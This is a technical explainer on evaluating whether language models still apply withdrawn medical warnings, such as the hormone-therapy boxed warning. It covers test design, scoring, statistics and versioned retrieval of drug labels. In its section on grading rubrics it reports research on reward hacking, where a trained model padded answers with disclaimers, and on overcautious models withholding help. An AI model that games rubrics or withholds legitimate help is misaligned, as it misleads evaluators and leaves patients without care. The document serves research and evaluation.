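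*WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, covers newer models. The models differed most on hormonal health, which includes hormone therapy. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.5% on that topic and OpenAI's o3 scored 62.4%. *WHBench* reports that variation between models on some topics is consistent with sensitivity to how recent a guideline is. But a topic score doesn't show whether a model lost points for repeating the dementia warning or for something unrelated.

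So a developer who wants to know whether a model still applies a particular withdrawn caution has to test it. The test isn't difficult, but there are several ways to get a reassuring result that means little.

### Four ways of asking

The easiest test is a direct question, such as "Does Estring have a boxed warning?", which checks whether the model has the current fact. Some questions should instead assume the old warning still applies ("Why does Estring have a boxed warning?"), because models tend to accept a question's premise. In the year-by-year experiment by Guan and colleagues, Google's MedGemma-4B agreed with both the old and the new advice in every year in 53% of cases. A tester who asked only about the new advice would have concluded in those cases that the model was up to date.

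The next tests use paraphrases, because a model that has learned a correction for one wording may fail to apply it to another. People say "black box", "the cancer warning" or "the scary label on my estrogen ring", and they misspell brand names.

A patient case tests whether the model can use the fact as well as state it. The old and new labels should lead to different advice in that case, because otherwise a correct answer doesn't show which label the model applied. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* used this design for hepatitis B, with five cases for which the World Health Organization's 2015 and 2024 guidelines give different treatment advice. GPT-4 agreed with the new guidelines 51% of the time from memory and 91% with access to them. For hormone therapy, a suitable case is a healthy 52-year-old with severe hot flashes who asks whether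 the risk of dementia is a reason to turn down an estradiol patch.

The last form is an open request that doesn't mention the warning, such as "Write a one-page handout for women starting Estring" or "My doctor gave me Estring, what should I know?" This form is closest to ordinary use and probably the hardest, because nothing in the prompt suggests that the label has changed. A model that passes the direct question but fails this one may have learned that the label changed without applying it, or it may tend to attach old safety advice to anything about hormones.

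Some of the cases should leave out details that a doctor would want, because a test made up only of thorough, well-written cases can miss unsafe answers. *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia* tested whether models would advise a second dose of insulin for a child with high blood sugar while an earlier dose might still be working. With a bare question, potentially unsafe answers ranged from 34% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 98% for ChatGPT's chat interface. When the prompt mentioned a recent dose or meal, such answers became very rare for all four systems.

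The developer should run all four forms closed-book, then again with the search and instructions the finished product will have. If the model fails only without search, the search results are compensating for an outdated belief, and the model may apply the old caution when a search returns nothing useful.

### Scoring the answers

Each answer gets one of five scores.

- **Current:** the answer follows the new label and includes the remaining cautions that matter to this person.
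- **Outdated:** it presents the withdrawn caution as still in force.
- **Mixed:** it combines old and new, for example by saying that the FDA removed the boxed warning and then advising the lowest dose for the shortest time because the label requires it.
- **Refused:** it declines, or sends the person to a doctor without answering.
- **Over-removed:** it drops a caution that still stands, for example by calling Estring safe for any woman.

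An answer can fit two of these categories at once. A reply that warns of dementia but not blood clots is both outdated and over-removed. It is therefore better to have the grader answer a few yes/no questions (does the reply state the withdrawn caution as current? does it include each required caution? does it answer at all?) and then calculate the score from the answers. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) takes a similar approach, with separate marks for keeping outdated content and for mixing old and new.

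"Mixed" should be a separate category because a model can learn both positions. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this an internal conflict, which arises when guidelines in the training text contradict each other. Graders should also read the reasons an answer gives. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an outdated recommendation is harder to spot when it comes with evidence that was valid at the time. If the conclusion is right but the reason is wrong ("new trials have proved hormones safe"), the model will probably get the next question wrong.

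Hundreds of answers are a lot for a physician to read, so most testers will use another language model as the grader. Model graders vary widely in how closely they agree with people. Bergamaschi and colleagues used a Gemini model, which gave the same score as physicians, on a four-point scale, for 89% of 200 plans. In the insulin study, the model grader and a human agreed very closely on whether an answer was potentially unsafe (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and less closely on whether its warning was adequate (0.74). But in *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a study of chatbots for rheumatology patients, the model grader agreed only weakly with physicians (0.38 on a comparable scale).

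A grader trained on the same old leaflets may also apply the outdated caution and mark a correct answer down for leaving out the dementia warning. Putting the change record in the grader's prompt addresses this. Bergamaschi and colleagues did something similar, giving their grader a checklist and the verified difference between the two editions. A physician should still score a sample by hand, including some answers from every category.

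### Control questions

Without control questions, a model that has stopped giving any warnings would get a perfect score. The controls are questions about cautions that still stand, written in the same four forms. There should be roughly as many of them as questions about the withdrawn caution.

The most useful test questions where a caution still applies are closely related to the caution that was withdrawn. For example, a woman with a uterus might ask about using an estrogen gel on its own, which still has a boxed warning about endometrial cancer. A woman who has had a stroke might ask about Estring, which its leaflet still says she should not use. Other questions can cover different drugs, such as whether to test for tuberculosis before starting a TNF inhibitor, or warnings the FDA has recently added, such as the one about sudden vision loss with GLP-1 drugs.

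Clozapine, an antipsychotic, makes a good control because the FDA withdrew a precaution against a danger that still exists. In June 2025, the FDA ended the drug's special safety programme but stated that the risk of severe neutropenia, a dangerously low level of certain white blood cells, remains (FDA, 2025). A model that has learned "the clozapine restrictions are gone" may fail to mention this risk.

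Multiple-choice controls should have wrong options that are hard to rule out. Rayeed and colleagues used diseases closely related to the correct one as wrong options, and added an option for not having enough information so that a model could abstain instead of guessing.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer writes 200 different questions about hormone therapy, 50 in each form, and asks the model each one once.

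| Form | Current | Outdated | Mixed | Refused | Over-removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 44 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Paraphrase | 41 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Patient case | 30 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Open request | 24 | 15 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 139 | 30 | 18 | 3 | 10 |

Thirty outdated answers out of 200 is 15%. Another 200 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different figure, and the 95% confidence interval, which expresses that uncertainty, is about 11% to 21% by the Wilson method. This method works better with small samples than the textbook formula, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points.

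Outdated-content retention is the share of answers that still contain superseded guidance. It is higher, at 48 in 200, or 24%, because it includes the mixed answers. A developer who reports only the 15% should say that it excludes them.

The total also obscures the most useful finding, which is that the model gave outdated answers to 4% of direct questions but 30% of open requests. With only 50 questions in each form, these figures are imprecise (about 1 to 13% and 19 to 44%), but the intervals don't overlap. The model can usually give the new label when asked directly but often fails to use it in open requests, so training it on the same fact again would probably achieve little.

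### Why paraphrases are not separate trials

If the developer had instead written 40 questions and asked each in five wordings, the 200 answers would carry less information. A model that wrongly answers one wording by stating that Estring has a boxed warning will probably make the same mistake on the other four, so those answers add little. The same is true of asking an identical question five times. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes the error look smaller than it is.

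A standard formula, which *GYROval* (2026) takes from survey research, gives the size of the problem:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of answers per question and ρ (rho) is how strongly those answers are correlated, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. With five wordings per question and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 200 answers are equivalent to about 67 independent ones, and the interval around 15% widens to about 8 to 25%. If ρ is 1, the 200 answers are equivalent to only 40.

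The usual way to avoid guessing ρ is to group all answers to the same underlying question into a cluster and calculate the uncertainty from the clusters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes the resulting standard error as a sliding scale between the two extremes. Bergamaschi and colleagues ran every case five times, averaged the runs, and resampled whole cases to get their intervals. There can be far fewer clusters than answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them as one cluster, so the 670 judged answers in one of its measurements come from 52 clusters.

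Paraphrased test questions are worth including because they show whether a correction holds across wordings, but they can't replace questions about new situations with different products, patients and reasons for asking.

### How many passes are enough

If a repaired model gives no outdated answers in testing, the failure rate the developer can rule out depends on how many answers were tested. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would have about a 4.9% chance (0.99^300) of passing 300 independent tests in a row. The developer therefore needs about 300 straight passes to claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of straight passes approximates this upper limit, so 100 passes give a limit of about 3% and 30 passes give about 10%.

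Clustering matters here too, because 300 passes from 60 questions, each asked in five wordings, could count as only 60 independent passes. That would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 5%. The claim also covers only the kinds of question tested, so passes on 300 direct questions are little evidence of whether the model still puts the old caution in handouts.

A developer needs fewer questions to show that a repair has helped if the improvement is large. By the usual approximation, an 80% chance of detecting a fall in outdated answers from 15% to 5% requires about 140 independent questions for each version of the model, and detecting a fall from 15% to 10% requires nearly 700. Putting the same questions to both versions usually reduces these numbers, because the difficulty of each question cancels out. The developer should compare the controls in the same way. If outdated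 answers fall from 15% to 2% while over-removed answers rise from 5% to 12%, the repair has reduced one error but increased another that may be more dangerous.

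## Whether lifting a restriction is harder to teach than adding one

Language models may learn new restrictions more readily than they drop withdrawn ones. Doctors may have done something similar with varenicline, since prescribing had barely recovered three years after the FDA removed its boxed warning. There are decent arguments for expecting the same of models, but nobody appears to have tested this on drug warnings, and the most similar experiments have conflicting results.

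### Why removals might be harder

In 2026 the label for Wegovy lost a warning about suicidal thoughts and gained one about NAION, a rare condition that causes sudden loss of vision. Every copy of the new label will contain a sentence on NAION, so a model trained on those copies repeatedly practises producing it. Removing the warning about suicidal thoughts adds no sentence for the model to practise, and nothing in the new label contradicts the older copies that include that warning.

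*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) draws on an older theory of belief change that distinguishes contraction, which drops a belief without asserting its opposite, from revision, which accommodates new information. Removing a paragraph from a label is a contraction. The FDA's January notice gives a model more to learn from, because it states that the agency found no increased risk of suicidal thoughts. A developer can therefore give the model this statement, which the new label lacks.

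Lifting a restriction may also be harder because many older documents still state it, whereas documents that predate a new caution mostly don't mention the subject. But the amount of old text isn't the only factor, since all fourteen models tested by Guan and colleagues preferred current advice to older advice. That result can't show whether new cautions are easier to learn, because the benchmark's rules excluded cases where the newer guideline introduced an eligibility condition or treatment pathway that the older one had never defined.

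The remaining argument is that if human or model graders take off more points for a missing warning than for a needless one, training on their scores will favour keeping every warning, including withdrawn ones.

### How medical benchmarks score warnings

Many medical benchmarks now score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025, has physician-written rubrics for 5,000 conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and that the grader divides an answer's total by the positive points available.

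*OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces part of the rubric for a question about neck pain from leaning over a phone. An answer gains 9 points for instructions on relieving the strain and improving posture, and 6 for suggesting less texting. It loses 5 if it doesn't advise seeking professional help if certain symptoms worsen or numbness develops. If these were the only criteria, leaving out that advice would lower a perfect answer's score from 100% to 67%, but adding three unnecessary warnings wouldn't change it.

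HealthBench and RubricHub, a collection of rubrics used for training, also give most of their weight to what an answer includes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort HealthBench's criteria by what they check. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carry 76.1% of the weight, and safety disclaimers alone carry 18.6%. Criteria that check for errors or unwanted content carry 22.5%. In RubricHub, criteria that reward inclusion carry 90.2%, and those that check for errors or unwanted content carry 8.6%.

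Mahmoud and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the medical rubrics. Its success rate on the disclaimer criteria rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain in any category, and its answers nearly tripled in length. When three stronger models compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained version on 78.4% of prompts. Training on such rubrics can evidently teach a model to add cautions, but the experiment didn't test whether any were out of date.

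Other scoring schemes also tend to penalize missing cautions more than needless ones. The instructions in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) give an essential fact or safety check a weight of 5 but deduct only 1 or 2 points for a "pitfall", and some pitfalls are failures to mention something. *GAPS* (2025) puts violating a contraindication in its most serious tier and irrelevant statements in its least serious. In *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026), an answer that omits an essential caveat scores 2 out of 5 for avoiding harm, and no level of that scale mentions needless caveats. The proposal does call for a list, drawn up before grading, that separates mandatory cautions from optional ones, but someone would have to remove a withdrawn caution from it.

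These weights are partly sensible, since missing a contraindication can kill someone and an irrelevant sentence rarely does. But excess caution can harm patients too. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) compares the incentives in AI training to those behind defensive medicine, where doctors order unnecessary tests because they get into trouble only for the tests they omit. He tested six models on 60 clinical scenarios and scored the harm done by withholding help. One grader, Gemini 3 Flash, found no such harm in 477 of the 551 answers that a more structured evaluation had flagged. Physicians using the same rubric agreed with Gemini about as well as they did with each other, so the rubric was probably at fault. Gringras chose scenarios where caution and good care conflict, so the rate doesn't carry over to ordinary questions.

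Benchmarks can penalize needless warnings. *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026) counts both raising alarm over a normal result and calling an abnormal result normal as safety harms. The share of criteria that are penalties varies between benchmarks, and *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) reports a share of 39% for MentalHealthBench. However, a penalty only helps here if it covers the specific needless warning. In HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark built from clinicians' questions, five model judges found by majority vote that 89.1% of conversations lacked a criterion the prompt implied.

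The bias towards rewarding cautions is therefore fairly well documented, but its effect on withdrawn cautions is still a guess. The age of the grading criteria may matter as much as their weighting. HealthBench came out six months before the FDA asked for changes to the warnings on hormone therapy, so any criterion it has on those warnings presumably follows the old label.

### ChronoEvo: guideline changes with the new text supplied

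ChronoEvo is the largest test of how models handle changes in medical guidance. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* introduced it in October 2026. The researchers took the guideline histories that Guan and colleagues had collected and had GPT-5 extract changes in the recommendations, then check each one against both versions in a separate pass. This left 1,709 changes of 12 kinds, including additions, removals, replacements and changes in eligibility.

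In the main test, a model received the old recommendation and the relevant passages of the new guideline, each with its year, and had to write the updated recommendation. GPT-5 graded the answer without being told which kind of change it was. An answer recognised the change if it reflected its general direction, and fully incorporated the change if it included every clinically important part. Suppose a guideline lowers the starting age for a screening test from 50 to 45 for people at average risk. The answer "start at 45" recognises the change but doesn't fully incorporate it, because it omits the average-risk condition.

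All 14 models recognised far more changes than they fully incorporated. These six cover the range:

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

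Larger models did better overall, but the gap between recognition and full incorporation narrowed slowly with size. The gap was only 1.5 percentage points smaller for Qwen3-32B than for Qwen3-4B, which has one-eighth as many parameters, and that difference could be due to chance.

GPT-5 extracted and verified the changes and graded the answers, so its mistakes could have affected every stage. When the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol regrade Qwen3-4B's answers, the gap narrowed only slightly, from 32.3 to 31.4 points. An orthopedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon also graded 300 answers without seeing the automatic scores. They judged that 92.3% recognised the change, 52.0% fully incorporated it and 79.3% were clinically correct. GPT-5 was slightly more lenient, judging that 57.3% of the same answers fully incorporated the change. Of the 144 answers the surgeons found incomplete, 61 were also clinically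 wrong. The sample overrepresented some kinds of change, so its percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark.

Qwen3-4B did not fully incorporate 41.5% of the changes, but only 5.9% of its answers retained outdated guidance. More common faults included dropping a qualifier, making only part of the change and getting the strength of the recommendation wrong.

The researchers also tried telling Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence ahead of conflicting older guidance. Retention of outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, answers that mixed old and new fell from 4.5% to 2.7%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation of the new evidence hardly changed (58.5% to 59.3%, within chance). When a caution has been withdrawn, such an instruction is worth including because it removes some of the outdated content, but it probably won't make the model state what remains in force.

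### Old guidance changed, or new guidance added

ChronoEvo's breakdown by kind of change looks at first like a test of the asymmetry claim. It covers only Qwen3-4B's answers. These four kinds show the main pattern in outdated-content retention:

| Kind of change | Cases | Answers retaining outdated guidance | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation added | 541 | 3.0% | 1 (comparison group) |
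| Strength or certainty changed | 149 | 10.7% | 4.40 (1.84 to 10.54) |
| Eligible population expanded | 104 | 10.6% | 3.61 (1.33 to 9.80) |
| Eligible population restricted | 65 | 9.2% | 3.50 (1.34 to 9.14) |

The odds are the number of answers that retained outdated guidance divided by the number that didn't. For expansions, the percentage corresponds to 11 answers that did and 93 that didn't, or odds of about 0.12. For additions, it corresponds to 16 and 525, or about 0.03. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 3.9. The adjusted ratio of 3.61 accounts for differences in text length, the years between guideline versions, and the wording shared by the old and new recommendations. The intervals are wide because each figure depends on only a few answers.

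If loosening were harder to teach than tightening, old guidance should have persisted clearly more often after expansions than after restrictions. The two rates are nearly the same, but the rate for restrictions is based on only six answers. The 95% Wilson intervals are about 4% to 19% for restrictions and 6% to 18% for expansions, so there could easily be a real difference in either direction.

A guideline that expands its eligible population can add a precaution, as when it extends tuberculosis testing to more patients, or relax a limit, as when it extends a drug to more patients. ChronoEvo puts both kinds of change in the same category, and its category for changes in strength also mixes recommendations that became firmer with ones that became weaker.

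The data do support a contrast between changing old guidance and adding new guidance. Changes to procedures also had higher odds than additions (2.60). A simple explanation is that the earlier guideline didn't contain the added recommendation, so the model has little outdated guidance to retain, regardless of how well it learns.

Models fully incorporated 72.0% of removals (54 of 75), the highest rate for any kind of change, and 41.1% of replacements (30 of 73), the lowest. This was the only difference between two kinds that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the overall variation across the 12 kinds could be chance (P = 0.068). Models also did worse when the new recommendation was long, which may help to explain the result, since a removal often leaves less to write. Removals therefore seem manageable when the new text is in the prompt, but this is weak evidence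 about models answering from memory, where the missing sentence and the volume of old text would matter most.

Removing a recommendation also doesn't always remove a caution. Dropping a recommendation to test everyone for tuberculosis withdraws a precaution, but dropping a recommendation to use a drug makes a guideline more restrictive. ChronoEvo counts both as removals. It doesn't cover drug labels, and it lists drug safety communications and regulatory actions as future work.

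### Experiments that compare the two directions

The closest support for the claim comes from intensive care. Zeng and Zhang, who also worked on ChronoEvo, had Qwen3-8B estimate a patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours (*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, 2026). They then made the patient's breathing measurements worse or better by matched amounts, starting each time from the same earlier estimate. A large decline in the measurements raised the estimate by 45.2 percentage points, while an equally large improvement lowered it by only 25.6.

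Part of that difference is arithmetic, since an estimate of 20% can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. Zeng and Zhang therefore divided each change by the room available in its direction. The model still reacted more to bad news when the evidence was moderate or strong, but slightly more to good news when the evidence was subtle. A tendency to react more to bad news could plausibly make models adopt warnings more readily than they drop them, but reading a patient's oxygen levels is a different task from learning that a rule has changed.

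An experiment on content moderation suggests the opposite. In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) first asked two small models, without giving them a policy, whether to remove or allow health claims and potentially hateful posts. They then instructed the models to follow a more permissive policy or a stricter one, and counted how many of the original decisions the models reversed.

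| Model and content | "Remove" decisions reversed by permissive policy | "Allow" decisions reversed by stricter policy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, health claims | 69.4% | 10.2% |
| Mistral-7B, health claims | 80.0% | 67.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hate speech | 50.9% | 48.0% |
| Mistral-7B, hate speech | 73.4% | 58.1% |

Loosening succeeded more often than tightening in all four comparisons, contrary to the claim that lifting a restriction is harder to teach. But the two columns cover different items. The count for the stricter policy also seems to include items that policy would allow, such as posts labelled neither hateful nor offensive, where the model may have been right not to change its answer.

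Barreto and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on examples of each policy. Permissive training still had the higher success rate in three of the four comparisons. The exception was Llama on health claims, where permissive training succeeded on 33.1% of items and stricter training on 45.2%. The permissive training set was short of examples, though, and most of them were labelled "remove".

Park and colleagues found that models can also react too strongly to a withdrawal. In their simplest task, a model has to pick the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both, so B should still win after the user withdraws its priority. Ten models all began with the right answer, but on average they kept it only 46.7% of the time. When the withdrawal meant that another candidate should win, they were right 93.1% of the time. Letting the models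 reason briefly raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. In a separate test on five of the models, telling them to review the remaining evidence improved results by only about 3 points on average across four tasks.

Estring presents the same problem. Suppose a woman who has had a stroke asks about the ring, and the prompt includes a notice that the FDA has removed the boxed warning. The leaflet still rules the ring out for her, but a model that drops all caution because one reason for it was withdrawn would tell her the ring is fine. When the notice is in the prompt, dropping too much caution may therefore be a bigger danger than keeping the old warning.

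### A matched-pair experiment

Comparing the two fairly requires pairs of label changes that differ only in whether a warning is added or removed. The GLP-1 drugs provide a good starting pair. The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026) lists the three brands that lost the suicidality warning, Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound, among the drugs gaining the NAION warning. According to FDA's *MedWatch Alert* (2026), the new warning goes in the warnings and precautions section, where the old one was, so both changes involve the same drugs, agency and part of the label.

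The dates are the trouble. The FDA requested the removal in January 2026 and required the addition in November, which distorts any comparison of what models remember:

| Model's training text ends | Text on the removal | Text on the addition | Likely closed-book result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | None | None | Old warning stays and new one is missing, whatever the model's ability to learn |
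| July 2026 | About six months | None | Removal looks easier |
| December 2026 | About eleven months | A few weeks | Removal still has a head start |

A developer who tested a model with a July cutoff might conclude that models learn removals more easily than additions, when the model had no chance to learn the addition. The model might still mention NAION because of earlier research on the risk, which would make the result even harder to interpret.

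The first experiment should therefore be open-book. The tester gives the model the old label section and asks for a patient handout, then repeats the request with the FDA's notice added. The model passes if the first handout follows the old label and the second makes the right change while keeping the other cautions. Scoring only the second handout would be misleading, because a model that never mentions risks would pass every removal and fail every addition, and a model that lists every risk it knows would do the reverse.

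The warnings also differ in ways that may make one easier for a model to write about than the other. Suicidal thoughts are a familiar worry with many drugs, while NAION affects roughly 2 to 10 in every 100,000 people over 50 each year. The tester can control for this with two invented notices, one adding the suicidality warning to a label without it and one removing the NAION warning from a label that has it. Each warning then appears once as an addition and once as a removal, much as Zeng and Zhang moved the same patient in both directions.

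The notices should match in length and wording apart from the change itself. In *IatroBench*, Gringras compared questions from patients with questions from doctors, but every pair also differed in wording and in at least one clinical detail, so he could measure only the combined effect. Models may also distrust an invented notice about a real drug, which is a reason to repeat the test with fictional drugs.

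In a hypothetical test of 200 such pairs, the model gets both directions right in 130, only the addition right in 40, only the removal right in 20, and neither right in 10. Only the 60 pairs with different results in the two directions affect the difference between them. Additions succeed 10 percentage points more often, with a 95% interval of about 3 to 17 points if the pairs are independent. If all 200 pairs concern the same two warnings, they are not independent, and the result applies only to those warnings. A general claim would require testing label changes for several dozen drugs.

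Testing the explanations about missing sentences and old text requires a separate training experiment. A researcher could invent drugs and write the same number of old and new documents about each. One copy of an open model would train on documents where a warning appears only in the new ones, and a second copy on documents where it appears only in the old ones. Changing the ratio of old to new documents would test whether quantity matters. A third copy would train on the same documents as the second, except that the new ones would state that the regulator had withdrawn the warning. If the third copy did much better than the second, the lack of such a statement would explain much of the difficulty, although training on statements that something is no longer true has its own difficulties.

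The grading explanation is the easiest to check. A tester could take a correct answer about Wegovy, make one copy that leaves out the NAION warning and another that adds back the suicidality warning, and see which loses more points under an existing rubric.

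## Supplying the current text through retrieval

With retrieval, the model reads the current text in its prompt and doesn't have to learn the change, so it matters much less whether models learn removals more slowly than additions. In *FDARxBench*, Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with FDA staff to test ten models on questions about 700 drug labels. On questions about a single fact, the models were right about 22% of the time from memory and about 79% of the time when the prompt contained the passage with the answer.

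The researchers already knew which passage that was, but a real product has to find it among thousands of labels, drop the superseded versions, and get the model to use and cite what it found. Most failures look the same to the user, because the old warning reappears in the answer. The developer should log the retrieved passages with every answer so that a tester can see whether the retrieval program supplied the wrong text or the model misused the right text.

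### Choosing the source

The best source for a question about a US drug label is the label itself, which is available in full from openFDA, the FDA's public data service. General text is a poor substitute because it is more likely to name a drug's uses than its contraindications. Rayeed and colleagues compared how often sources named the uses and contraindications of each of 574 drugs. The odds that Wikipedia or a sample of PubMed abstracts named one of a drug's uses were 2.19 times the odds that they named one of its contraindications. For whole FDA labels, which they found for 472 of the drugs, the ratio was 1.05. Devoting half of the PubMed search to harms barely helped, raising the share of contraindications found from 10.2% to 11.4%.

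They then gave three small models a passage from the drug's label instead of one from Wikipedia and PubMed. On the 135 contraindication questions where the label named the condition, accuracy rose 15.8 points, from 40.0% to 55.8%. On the other 211, where the label didn't name it, accuracy fell 4.9 points. The overall gain works out to about 3 points. Some of these mismatches are only differences in wording, since the answer key might say "adult-onset myasthenia gravis" where the label says "myasthenia gravis". On questions about what a drug treats, label passages raised accuracy by 3.4 points when they named the condition and lowered it by 11 when they didn't, so it makes sense to use labels only for safety questions.

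These results are another reason not to tell a model to be less cautious in general, since it would have to work out from memory which warnings to drop. Larger models probably know more contraindications than the small ones in the study. But in the tests by Xiong and colleagues, the best model without a label, Claude Opus, answered only 37% of the single-fact questions correctly.

*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* favors official sources in its scoring. DrugAudit is a set of 3,772 questions based on records from eight drug databases. A citation to an FDA label scores 1.0, and a citation to an aggregator such as DrugCentral scores 0.5. DrugClaw, the retrieval system tested on it, averaged 0.92 for its citations. Its answers scored up to 0.69 for correctness, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5 without retrieval, but DrugClaw had an advantage because it queries the databases the questions came from. Access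 to sources isn't enough to ensure good answers, since ToolUniverse, which also looks things up, scored 0.15 and declined to answer 88% of the questions.

This way of scoring sources doesn't account for withdrawn cautions. An FDA label from 2019 gets the same 1.0 as the current one, so a system can score well while citing a warning that has since been removed.

### Storing versions and finding the product

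The store should keep every version of a label and record each one's product, manufacturer, revision date, fetch date and replacement version. Old versions are useful for comparisons and questions about the past, but an ordinary search will keep returning them.

Most retrieval programs convert the question and each stored passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This method is bad at telling apart versions of the same text. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy whose limit changes from 30 days to 60. The embeddings of both versions are almost equally close to that of any question about the limit.

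Retrieval can do even worse when the correct version lacks what the user asks about. In *VersionRAG*, Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025) asked an ordinary retrieval system about a setting in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a programming library. Version 2.0 has no such setting, so the pages for later versions matched the question better and the right page ranked last of seven. A question about Estring's boxed warning has the same problem, except that the old labels contain a passage that matches the question very well and the new label contains none.

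The remedy is to select the version first and search only within it. Stuhlmann and colleagues found that organising the document store by version and filtering by version raised accuracy by 21 to 47 points. The filter can be simple. In one comparison, tagging each passage with its version gave 85.5% accuracy and a more elaborate graph of versions gave 86.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tests used software documentation and British legislation, so the size of the gain for drug labels is unknown.

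The program also has to pick the right product, and searching by ingredient can easily return the wrong one for hormones. DrugClaw converts different names for a drug, such as "acetaminophen" and "paracetamol", to a single name. Rayeed and colleagues pooled up to five labels per drug to cover different manufacturers. Both methods are generally sensible, but pooling by ingredient would combine the Estring ring with estradiol patches and pills, which have different warnings. The log would then show passages from several brands for a question about one.

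Keyword search avoids some of these errors but introduces others. When Xiong and colleagues compared methods on single-fact questions, the first result from a keyword search contained 56% of the passages needed, compared with 42% for an embedding search and 58% for a mixture of the two. With ten results, the mixture found 81%. But keyword search depends on spelling. *FDA approves labeling changes for six menopausal hormone therapy products* (Eglovitch, 2026) lists the estrogen gel Divigel as "Divugel", so a search for the correct name would miss that entry.

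### When the old and new warnings are both current

Filtering out superseded versions isn't enough for hormone therapy, because the FDA is revising the labels product by product. Only nine labels had changed by October 30, 2026, when EconoTimes reported that the agency was still reviewing submissions from 29 companies, so more labels were probably waiting than had changed. The latest official label for a product still under review can contain the whole old boxed warning.

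Some news reports add to the confusion by repeating the loose wording of the press material. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA to remove boxed warnings from hormone therapies for menopause*, wrote that the agency was removing references to all three risks from product labeling. Clarke (2026), in *FDA approves label changes for first batch of menopausal hormone therapy products*, wrote that boxed warnings "were removed" from all six products approved in February, although Divigel, which contains estrogen alone, keeps its boxed warning for endometrial cancer.

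Sorting by date doesn't help much either. On October 20, FDA (2026) announced the first generic version of Climara Pro, a patch that combines estrogen with a progestogen. The announcement lists the contraindications, including breast cancer, blood clots and liver disease, but doesn't mention a boxed warning. A program that favours recent documents would rank it highly, and a model could wrongly infer from this omission that the boxed warning is gone.

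Suppose someone asks whether Estring has a boxed warning, and the program searches everything it holds without filtering. These are all real documents that it could return:

| Document | Date | What a model might conclude from it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer's boxed warning page for professionals | Online in 2024 | Yes, for four dangers |
| DrugCentral's copy of the label | Old text, still online in August 2026 | Yes |
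| News report of the FDA's plan | November 2025 | Three risks are leaving the label altogether |
| News report of the first six approvals | February 2026 | No |
| Announcement of the generic patch | October 2026 | Nothing about Estring |
| Estring's new leaflet | 2026 | No, and perhaps it never did |

The most useful addition is the class-level notice, in which the FDA sets out what it has asked the makers of all these products to remove and what it has asked them to keep. The notice can't show whether a particular company has made the change, so the program needs the product's label as well. Together they give a clear answer for each kind of product:

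| Product | Current label | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Estring | No boxed warning | The FDA approved the removal in February 2026 |
| Divigel | Boxed warning for endometrial cancer | The other risks have left the box, and two of them remain elsewhere in the label |
| Estrogen-only patch awaiting approval | Full old boxed warning | The box is still on this label; the FDA has asked the maker to remove everything except endometrial cancer |

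A model given only the label would correctly tell the patch user that her product has the full warning, but would omit that the agency has asked for most of it to be removed. If it had only the notice, it would tell her that her label has already changed, which is false.

### Retrieving the notice of removal

The notice is also needed for products whose labels have changed, because a label without a warning doesn't record that there used to be one. Stuhlmann and colleagues call this an implicit change, meaning one that neither version states. Searching the versions can't find it, however many passages the search returns. When their system builds its store, it compares each version with the next, has a language model describe the differences, and saves each description as a separate entry. Accuracy on questions about implicit changes was 21 to 36 points higher with these entries than without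 them.

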